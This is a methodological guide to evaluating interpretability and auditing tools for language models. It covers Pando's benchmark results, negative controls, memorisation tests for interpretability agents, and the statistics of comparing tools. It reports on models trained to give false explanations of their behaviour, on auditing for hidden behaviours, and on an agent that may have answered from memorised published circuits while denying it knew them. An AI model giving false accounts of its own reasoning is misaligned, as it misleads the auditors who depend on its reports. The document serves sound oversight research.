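The tools include gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each input token would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". A field's importance is the sum of its tokens' scores. Relevance patching does the same with modified rules for calculating the gradients. The other tools are the logit lens, sparse autoencoder features, and circuit tracing, which graphs the features that lead from the input to the answer.

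### What the tools added

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on the 90 unseen inputs, averaged over subjects and depths.

| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no-tool baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
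| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true explanations of their behavior, asking them worked better than any tool. When their explanations were false, asking did worse than the examples alone, because GPT-5.1 sometimes accepted them. For models not trained to explain themselves, relevance patching gave an uplift of 4.7 points. The last three tools in the table gave no reliable benefit, and circuit tracing did worse than the baseline in two of the three columns.

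Some of relevance patching's advantage might also be available without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 candidate decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts the output for each new input by majority vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. For models that gave false explanations, relevance patching was only 0.2 points better than this program. The program has an unfair advantage because it was written for rules that are trees, and an auditor usually wouldn't know that the rule is a tree. But its scores show that GPT-5.1 didn't make full use of the examples, so a better no-tool predictor might have reduced the uplift.

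The scores above are for unseen inputs only. Zhong and colleagues' project page gives higher figures for the models without explanations, 81.7% for relevance patching and 77.5% for the baseline. The scores above rise to these figures if the ten examples count as correct predictions. Including items whose answers the predictor has seen raises every score and shrinks the uplift, here from 4.7 to 4.2 points.

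### Results by depth

The average hides large differences between easy and hard rules. This table covers the models without explanations.

| Evidence besides the ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no-tool baseline) | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Asking the model | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
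| Sparse autoencoder features | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |

At depth 1, ten examples are usually enough to work out the rule, so a tool can add little. At depth 4, no method does much better than guessing. The differences between tools appear at depths 2 and 3, where relevance patching scores more than six points above the baseline. An analyst who tested only depth-1 rules could report 94.6% for the logit lens and conclude that it works well, although the predictor scored 94.4% without it.

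At depth 4, a simple method that copies the answer of the most similar of the ten examples was right 59.0% of the time, which was better than most of the tools. Among the methods that used a language model, only relevance patching beat it.

Accuracy also greatly understates how useful relevance patching is to an analyst who only wants to know which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to compare the fields named in GPT-5.1's rule with those in the real one. At depth 4, F1 was 56.7% with relevance patching and 34.0% without a tool, a gain of 22.7 points, while accuracy rose by 3.6 points. The tool helped GPT-5.1 identify the right fields, but a depth-4 tree has 15 decision points, and ten examples aren't enough to work out what happens at each.

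### Why most of the tools failed

To find out what the tools were responding to, Zhong and colleagues studied the 80 car models without explanations. For every input, they used each tool's output to score each of the five two-valued fields. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was scored, what value it had, and whether it was part of the model's rule.

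For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores, while which field it was explained only 3%. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens gave some fields high scores whether or not the model used them.

Sparse autoencoder features had a similar problem. With one way of selecting features, descriptions mentioning the car's condition came up about 110 times per input when condition was irrelevant to the decision and 123 times when it mattered. Descriptions mentioning colour never came up, even for models that decided by colour. By contrast, relevance patching's average score for colour was 1.8 when colour was irrelevant and 10.0 when it was part of the rule.

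Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools reveal what the model represents, while gradients reveal what it uses to decide. A model that reads "used BMW" will represent both that the car is used and that it is a BMW, even if its decision depends on only one of these facts. This explanation fits the accuracy results, but the autoencoder scores came from counting words in feature descriptions, so they can't show whether the features lacked the information or the descriptions omitted it.

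### A search for something better

The tools might also have failed because the researchers used them badly. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method, which cost around $600. The agent began with a combination of gradients and asking the model, and tested 78 variants on the car models without explanations.

The agent switched to relevance patching within five minutes. Later it added a program that proposes simple rules that fit the examples, and it instructed GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. It tried and discarded more than 45 other changes, including sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and the logit lens. None provided a useful new source of information.

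The final version scored 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. On the other two subjects it scored 80.6% against 79.2%, and on models with false explanations it scored 79.5% against 78.7%. The confidence intervals overlap in all three comparisons. The improvement in naming the right fields was somewhat larger, at 2 to 5 points.

Even these small gains may not come from the model's internals. A no-tool predictor could also check its rule against every example, and a program could propose candidate rules without using gradients to choose which fields to try. Zhong and colleagues compare the final version with gradients and relevance patching, but not with a no-tool predictor that has the same improvements. An analyst who improves a tool's prompt should make the same changes to the baseline's prompt and rerun the baseline.

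The agent also mixed two kinds of evidence. When one field had by far the highest gradient score, the software included that field in the opening it gave the model, such as "no, because the mpg". The model continued with "is 35", and GPT-5.1 received the whole sentence as the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation of the gradient score.

### Two ideas of a fair comparison

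Pando gives every method the same inputs, so any difference in the scores must come from what the tool adds or from how the predictor uses it. If one method had 50 replies and another had only ten, the first might score higher just because it had more examples.

The alternative is to give each method a budget and use the method as well as possible within it. This is closer to real auditing, where auditors aren't limited to ten random inputs and some methods are useful mainly because they generate good inputs. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent question the model freely, up to a token limit. One of its tools, an automated tester called Petri, ran 106 test scenarios and kept the 50 most striking conversations. The sparse autoencoder tool used activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts.

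A budget comparison can underrate a tool that gets poor inputs. If none of the 50 prompts touches on the hidden behaviour, the autoencoder may have nothing relevant to show. More effort doesn't always help, though. When the agent had Petri's results, its success rate was 4.6 points lower than with chat alone, partly because it relied on Petri instead of exploring for itself.

The choice between the two designs can change the conclusion about whether a tool helps. AuditBench's best tool was text continuation, in which a second language model supplied many openings at once. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the tool was no better than chat. The tool's advantage came from better and more numerous inputs, so a comparison with identical inputs would not show it.

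In Pando, the uplift from relevance patching also depends on how many examples the predictor has. With only three examples, the uplift was about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. It shrank as the number of examples increased to 50, although the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. The tool is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or hard to get.

Suppose running a tool on ten health questions takes as long as collecting the model's replies to 40 more questions. Given the same ten questions, the predictor scores 80% with the tool and 74% without it. Given 50 questions and no tool, it scores 83%. The tool adds 6 points on the same ten questions, but the predictor would score 3 points higher if the analyst spent the time on more questions instead.

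Both comparisons in this example are correct, but they serve different purposes. Using identical inputs tests whether the tool's output contains information that the replies don't, while using equal budgets helps decide how to spend the next hour. The budget should include the time spent setting up the tool and adjusting its prompts, and the baseline should get the same amount of adjustment.

An analyst who doesn't want to choose can compare the methods at several budgets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) do this on a larger scale in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small networks to carry out audits and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, the number of queries it could make, and the network's size. They kept the best-scoring design for each combination. Joining the combinations with equal scores shows how much of one resource can replace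 another.

The value of access to a model's internals depended on the task. More queries and a larger network helped more than access did when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for another. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit of seeing the internals came from a single hidden layer. Each score is only a lower bound, since an untried design might do better.

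An analyst can do a small version of this by running the no-tool predictor with 10, 20 and 40 examples and the tool with 10. If the predictor needs 40 examples to match the tool, the tool saves 30 queries, and the analyst can compare that saving with the resources needed to run the tool.

### How far Pando's results go

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, with 2 billion parameters, and that their rules depend on fields that appear word for word in the input. Real behaviour may depend on something the text only implies, such as whether a user seems frightened. They also note that the tools had to work with random inputs, whereas an auditor would choose inputs that distinguish between the theories not yet ruled out.

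Pando argues that tools that fail under such simple conditions are unlikely to succeed under harder ones. This is persuasive for claims about which parts of an input drive a decision, but may not hold for other uses. Gradients score input tokens, so they suit a task whose answer is a list of words in the prompt. A sparse autoencoder might be more useful for a concept that is missing from the prompt, which Pando doesn't test. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma, so they may represent the retrained models less well. Mixing general text into the retraining data, which might have reduced this mismatch, didn't help.

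The training method may also have affected both the baselines and the tools. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models without explanations. In one example, an original model wrote nothing when asked for its reasons, while the retrained version could still explain itself. Asking is therefore a weaker baseline on the original models than it would be on a model that can still hold a conversation. The logit lens also improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability, so its poor score in Pando may partly reflect damage from training.

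The positive result for relevance patching needs testing on other tasks before an analyst relies on it. The finding that sparse autoencoders gave no uplift has more support, since Karvonen and colleagues also found no uplift from them in CHIVE.

### Baselines to run in a session

The analyst should run the baselines before the tool, starting with the cheapest. Problems with the items then come to light early, and the tool's score can't influence how much effort goes into the alternatives. For the health model, where the task is to predict whether it will recommend a doctor, a sensible order is:

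1. Always guess the more common answer, then copy the answer to the most similar example. Both take seconds.
2. Give the predictor the new questions with no examples and no tool. A high score means that general knowledge or clues in the wording are enough.
3. Add the shared examples of the model's behaviour. This is the main no-tool baseline, and its prompt should match the tool's prompt in everything except the tool's output.
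4. Ask the model to explain its answers to those examples, and add its explanations.
5. Spend what the tool would cost on more examples.
6. Run the tool with the shared examples from step 3.

If the predictor already gets 95% of the items right at step 3, the analyst needs harder items. If it does no better than guessing, the set may need easier items or more examples, because even a good tool might not raise the score. Pando's depth-1 and depth-4 rules show both problems.

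The difference between the results of steps 6 and 3 is the tool's uplift on identical inputs. Comparing step 6 with steps 4 and 5 shows whether asking the model or collecting more replies would have worked as well. For Pando's models without explanations, relevance patching is 4.7 points better than the examples alone but only 3.3 points better than asking the model. For the truthful models, it is 2.4 points worse than asking.

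Some steps need adapting to the claim being tested. A model usually can't report when one of its features fires, so step 4 makes little sense for a test of feature labels. Instead, the no-tool predictor can read the passages and activations that the labelling model used to write the label, and predict where else the feature will fire. If it does as well as a predictor that has only the label, the label is a convenient summary of those passages but adds no information to them.

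## Testing with false evidence, untrained models and remembered answers

Suppose a predictor scores 74% on questions about the health model without a tool and 80% with the tool's feature labels. The labels' content may have little to do with the six-point uplift. The labels also make the prompt longer and may lead the predictor to reason more carefully about each symptom. The analyst can check this with a negative control, which repeats the test with evidence that looks the same but is uninformative. If the predictor still scores 79%, the labels' content contributed almost nothing.

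| Control | What the analyst changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outputs | Which item each tool output goes with | The uplift disappears or turns negative |
| Random weights | The model's weights, replaced with noise | Scores for learned structure collapse |
| Random features | The tool's features, replaced with random directions | The real features score clearly higher |
| Changed truth | The fact under study, with the same task description | The answers change with the fact |

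If a score stays high under a control that should lower it, the fault may be in the tool, the items or the scoring rule, and the analyst has to work out which.

### Shuffling the tool's outputs

Shuffling is the control that takes the least work because it reuses outputs the analyst already has. The analyst pairs each question with the labels that the tool produced for another question, and keeps the predictor and its instructions the same. Some questions will get fitting labels by luck, so the analyst should repeat the shuffle. If the original labels were worthless, they would score higher than all 19 of 19 shuffled sets at most one time in 20.

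The shuffle has to break the link between the evidence and the answer. In Pando, each model applies one rule to every car, so a good tool points to the same few fields each time. Swapping outputs between cars would leave that information intact, so the analyst would need outputs from a model with a different rule. Such evidence is misleading and may push the score below the no-tool baseline, which would at least show that the predictor uses the evidence.

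### Models with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the random-weights control. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the classifier had learned. An analyst can repeat this check in minutes with any attribution tool by correlating its scores before and after randomising the model.

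In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used language models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. A third version had the weights from before training. They trained new autoencoders on each version, then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features per autoencoder and to perform the fuzzing test.

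They also built a version that ought to fail, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token every time it appeared, so no feature could track a word. Labels for this version scored close to chance, but labels for the randomised models often had an AUROC similar to that of the trained model's labels, especially at the larger sizes.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones by their label scores, and a 2024 study of chess models found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models, which fits the one-layer result. They suggest that chess differs from language because most words and concepts are rare in text, so text already has the sparse structure that autoencoders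 are designed to extract.

A random network can preserve much of that structure. It turns the word "small" into the same random vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to that word. One feature from a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The labelling model gave it a label about people or entities with authority over something, although the feature was only responding to a piece of a word.

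To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, measured on the passages where the feature fires most strongly. A feature that fires on a single word has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't show this rise.

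High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good, because features in the version built to fail also fired on many tokens, with no pattern a label could describe. Only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with accurate labels. An analyst can compute the entropy H of the "medical doubt" feature from activations already in memory. If nearly all the activation falls on the word "may", the label is too abstract.

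These results come from one family of models and one labelling model. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found learned features in a trained model, not that autoencoders fail to find them. A label can correctly predict where a feature fires even in a random network, so it takes more evidence to show that a model has learned a concept such as medical doubt.

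Random weights are of no use for testing predictions of behaviour, since a randomised model writes gibberish and never recommends a doctor.

### Random features in a trained model

Another control keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models.

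Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

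The researchers trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, keeping some parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The table gives averages over three training runs. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.5. Editing measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

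| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% accurate when the decoder stayed near its random starting values. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that were more than 70% accurate. All these tests used random passages as negatives, which are easy to rule out.

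Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. Their summary compares the trained autoencoders with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the random decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the decoder kept near its starting values. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the differences that weren't significant are poor evidence that the baselines perform equally well.

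The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r, so it could move as far as

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore turn w towards a real feature until their similarity was about 0.6, which is 30 times the typical chance value. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. The versions with a fully random encoder or decoder are cleaner controls, and on editing they did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder.

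To test whether autoencoder features are meaningful in groups rather than individually, Korznikov and colleagues probed with the five most relevant features. The best baseline was still only 3.0–7.9% behind. They add that people label and steer features one at a time, so meaning that exists only in groups wouldn't support this use. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

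In the probing results, even features with random firing patterns scored 0.638, partly because the test picks the best of 73,728 features and some will match a concept by chance. A control therefore has to choose from as many candidates as the tool does. SAEScientist-Bench uses a single random direction, which shows what a push of that size does to the output, but not how good the best of 131,072 random features would look by chance.

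Training each of these autoencoders took about 12 hours, which is too long for a session. An analyst can make random features without any training:

z = max(0, r·x − b)

Each random feature fires when the model's activation along a random direction exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the feature fires as often as a real one. The model that labelled the real features then labels 50 random ones, and those labels are scored on the same test. If the real features' labels average an AUROC of 0.85 and the random features' labels average 0.82, the score mostly reflects how well the labelling model can describe any pattern.

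### When the agent already knows the answer

None of these controls will catch an agent that remembers the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows that this is a particular danger with published circuits. The paper collects six published circuit analyses, with circuits of 8 to 64 components. Two cover the Mary-and-John task, in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M, and the other four cover comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box.

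The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to work out what each one does. It could view attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. On average it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

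The one-shot system, which ran no experiments of its own, agreed with the published analyses about as closely as the agent did. The agent's work looked more like research. For example, it replaced the people in the Mary-and-John sentence with a company and a client to see whether an attention head responds only to human names. A score based on the final answer does not measure this difference.

Some disagreements with the published analyses probably came from errors in the answer key, as with the "previous-token head" that usually attended elsewhere. In the box task, the published analysis describes a large group of heads as fetching the correct object. The researchers tested these heads on 500 prompts and found that one attended most to the correct object 90% of the time and another only 2%.

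Agreement with a published answer can also be misleading, because the model may remember that answer. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, without any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. The answer printed in the paper puts 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in the right groups and wrongly adds two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

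Claude's work gave little sign that it was remembering published answers. It never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. Its answers also contained mistakes, but an imperfect score doesn't rule out memory.

For the box task, Claude denied knowing the published circuit but described a plausible mechanism that broadly matched it. This may have been an informed guess, since the number of ways to look up an object in a list is limited. Guessing inflates the score just as memory does, and asking the model what it remembers won't reveal it.

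### Mixing real results with noise

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers gradually corrupted it on the Mary-and-John task. They permuted the values within each tool result and blended the permuted version with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × permuted

The results are real at α = 0 and fully scrambled at α = 1. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above it. The researchers conclude that memory alone can't explain the scores, because scrambling the results wouldn't lower the accuracy of a system that answered only from memory.

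The curve may have a flat part because Claude relied on its memory, or because the real pattern remained visible through the noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.85 of its attention. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps at least 0.3 × 0.85, or 0.26, while the permutation moves 0.60 to some other word. In a single sentence, that other word looks more important. But over ten sentences, each with its own permutation, the correct name gets about 0.26 every time while the false peak keeps moving. At α = 0.9, the correct name is guaranteed only 0.085, about what it would get if the head attended equally to twelve words. A careful reader with no memory of the circuit could therefore produce a similar curve.

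Both explanations may be partly right, because knowing what to look for makes a faint pattern easier to find. The researchers ran the test with three random seeds on one circuit, so it can't show whether the threshold would be the same elsewhere.

Shuffling whole results between heads would be a sharper test. If the software returns a previous-token head's results whenever the agent asks about head 9.9, the evidence is coherent but contradicts the published finding that head 9.9 copies names. An agent that relies on memory will repeat that finding instead of describing the previous-token head shown in the evidence.

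### Scoring the groups by swapping heads

The same paper proposes a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair, the researchers swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what they write (OV). They then measured the change in the next-token predictions over 40 examples:

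distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the predictions before the swap, P, and after it, Q, is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q.

A silhouette score then measures how well the groups fit these distances. For each head, a is the average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), so a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 give 0.6. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and separate, and a negative score means heads are closer to another group than to their own.

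| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The random groups are the negative control, and the score passes this test because every other grouping scored better than they did. On four of the five tasks, the score also tended to be higher for groupings that agreed more closely with the published groups. On Pythia there was almost no relationship (a rank correlation of 0.03).

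The score has large gaps, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, which excludes the year-comparison circuit because that circuit includes MLP layers. It tests how a system groups the heads but not how it describes them, so a system could group them correctly and give every group a false function. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look interchangeable, even if their functions differ. An agent could also raise its score by reciting the published groups for GPT-2 from memory, which would earn 0.21, far above its real average.

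### Changing the truth behind the same task

A more direct test for memory is to change the correct answer without changing the question. Wan and Zhu (2026) did this in *TwinLab-Bench*, a benchmark that gives an agent a real laboratory's notes and lets it request experiments. A second agent returns results based on the laboratory's records. In 11 cases, Wan and Zhu replaced the true cause of a problem with another documented cause and adjusted the results to match, but kept the task description and notes word for word.

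An agent that remembered the original study would give the old answer. In ten of the eleven cases, the agent ran at least one experiment that the change affected. Its conclusion followed the new cause in eight of those ten. In another it got only the direction right, and in the last its conclusion was consistent with the new cause but unverified.

To test whether an agent's answer comes from the model it is studying, the analyst can swap the model. In Seer's tutorial on the secret gender preference, the analyst could load a version that prefers to think the user is male, keeping the same name and instructions. An agent that still reports a preference for female users hasn't learned it from the model.

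### A short check for remembered answers

An analyst can test for memory in a few steps before trusting a score on a published circuit or model:

1. **Ask without tools.** In a new session with no web access, ask the agent's model what it knows about published work on the task. In a separate session, ask for the most likely answer. Grade both against the key, and put the same questions to the judge's model.
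2. **Run the task with no evidence.** Give the agent the full instructions but have every tool call refused. A score above chance must come from memory, guessing or clues in the text.
3. **Renumber the components.** Have the software translate head numbers, so that a request for head 9.9 returns the results for head 9.2. The order of heads within a layer has no effect on what the model computes, so the task is just as hard. Translate the agent's answers back before grading them.
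4. **Compare the scores.** If renumbering lowers the score substantially, the original score relied partly on memory.

The first step isn't enough on its own, since Claude guessed the box mechanism while denying that it knew the circuit. Recognising a source also doesn't always help. In TwinLab-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 43.3 points on the nine tasks whose source it could name and 43.2 on the 22 it didn't recognise. Wan and Zhu also tested two models on 33 tasks with no experiments allowed, and neither model passed any.

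Nobody has published an analysis of the health model, so an agent has nothing to remember about it. The agent can still guess, especially if the model's folder has a name like "hedging_finetune_v2". The analyst should rename such folders before running the second step.

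## Measuring whether the task set separates good tools from bad ones

A benchmark is discriminative if its scores reliably separate tools that differ in quality. A task set can pass every negative control and still not be discriminative, because real labels can score far above shuffled ones while a good labelling tool and a bad one get the same score.

### Running tools of known quality

The analyst can start with a known-groups check, which means running one tool that should do well and one that should fail. Suppose each of 40 items pairs a feature's label with a passage, and a predictor has to say whether the feature fires. The good tool can be labels that a person has corrected against dozens of other passages, and the bad tool can be those same labels swapped between features. If the predictor gets 33 items right with the corrected labels and 21 with the swapped ones, the task set passes.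 If it gets 24 and 21, the analyst shouldn't compare any tools on the set before finding out why the scores are so close. The items may be ambiguous, the predictor may be too weak to apply a label, or the corrected labels may be less accurate than they seemed.

The good tool also establishes the maximum score. If the model has a planted decision rule, the analyst can give the predictor that rule. If the predictor then gets only 80% right, the remaining errors come from faults in the items or the predictor, and no tool can raise the score above 80%.

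A task set that separates a good tool from a very bad one may still miss smaller differences. Label scores separated trained models from the noise-fed model that Heap and colleagues built to fail, but often couldn't separate them from randomised models. An analyst who worries about unlearned features therefore needs to include a randomised model in the comparison, and one who wants to compare labelling tools needs to include a mediocre labelling tool. One simple way to make such a tool is to show the labelling model three passages per feature instead of twenty. If the resulting labels score as well as those made from twenty, either three passages are enough or the task set is too coarse to detect the difference.

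The opposite check is a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs one on two samples of the same model, where the true difference is zero. The analyst can label the features twice with one tool and compare the two batches as if they came from different tools. If the batches' scores differ by six points, a six-point gap between two different tools is poor evidence that one is better.

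The same paper fixes equivalence bounds in advance. An analyst might decide that differences under 5 points don't matter, and call two tools equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies between −5 and 5. Failing to find a difference isn't enough to show equivalence, because a test on a small task set misses most differences.

### Comparing two tools on the same items

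Suppose tools A and B both run on the 40 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 24 | 8 |
| A wrong | 1 | 7 |

A scores 80% and B 62.5%. The 31 items on which they agree say nothing about which is better, so the test uses only the nine on which they disagree. If the tools were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

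p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 0.039

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. An analyst who treated the two scores as coming from different items would get a p-value of about 0.08. The same two scores can also come with much weaker evidence of a difference. If A had won 13 disagreements and B 6, the scores would still be 80% and 62.5%, but p would be 0.17. The analyst therefore has to save the result for each item as well as the totals.

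Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs. If each tool runs once per item and every answer is right or wrong, it reduces to

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of items on which the tools disagree and δ is the true difference between their scores. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is 7.85. If two tools disagree on 20% of items and differ by 5 points, the analyst needs 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 items. If they disagreed on only 10%, about 306 would do.

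Solving the same equation for δ with 40 items and 20% disagreement gives about 18 points. The better tool has to win 95% of the disagreements to be that far ahead. This estimate is optimistic because the formula relies on a normal approximation. The exact test would detect an 18-point difference in only about 70% of such sets.

Forty items are still enough for the known-groups check, where the gap is large. With a 30-point gap and 40% disagreement, the formula gives 27 items. But forty is far too few for choosing between two decent tools. If the answer key comes from measured activations, the analyst can usually include several hundred passages, since running the predictor takes most of the resources. Items about prompt edits take far more.

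### Intervals and multiple comparisons

Miller bases standard errors on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method fails on sets with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller sets it did so even less often. Resampling the items (the bootstrap) didn't solve the problem.

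The usual formula for standard error fails most clearly at the extremes. If a tool gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the analyst were certain that the tool never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for a difference between scores. They find no disadvantage to these methods on large sets, so an analyst might as well use them every time.

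For the table above, a simple Bayesian calculation starts by treating every value of A's long-run share of the disagreements as equally likely. After the 8–1 split, the probability that A's share is above one half is 98.9%. Many readers will find this easier to interpret than a p-value of 0.039.

Comparing more tools creates more chances for a lucky result. Five tools make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, tests every pair and corrects for the number of pairs, which stops a user from reporting only the ones that look interesting. One of its corrections, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10 = 0.005. The 8–1 split would miss this threshold, and so would 8–0, with a p-value of 0.008. An analyst who cares about only one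 comparison can avoid the correction by naming that comparison before the run.

### Items that are too easy or too hard

A task can separate two tools only if they get different results on it. Its difficulty is usually measured as p, the share of tools that pass it, so a high value means an easy task. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is zero when every tool passes or every tool fails.

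A set with too many easy items has a ceiling effect. If the no-tool predictor already gets 36 of 40 items right, a perfect tool can improve only four answers. Improving all four gives p = 0.125 on the exact test, so no tool could show a significant uplift on this set. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, even when they all go in the same direction.

Too many hard items cause a floor effect, which is less obvious when the questions have yes-or-no answers. Two predictors that are both guessing will disagree on half the items, and each item will have a difficulty near 0.5 and the highest possible variance, but none of that variance is informative. Pando's depth-1 rules came close to the ceiling, and its depth-4 rules came close to the floor.

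To distinguish useful variance from guessing, test designers calculate an item's discrimination, the correlation between the result on that item and the score on all the others:

r_i = corr(x_i, S − x_i)

Here x_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the total score. Subtracting x_i from S prevents the item from correlating with itself. Suppose six tools score 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 on the other 39 items. If only the top three get item 7 right, its discrimination is 0.88. If only the bottom three do, it is −0.88, and the analyst should check the answer key.

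### Item response theory

Item response theory combines difficulty and discrimination in one model. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the probability that model i gets item j right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

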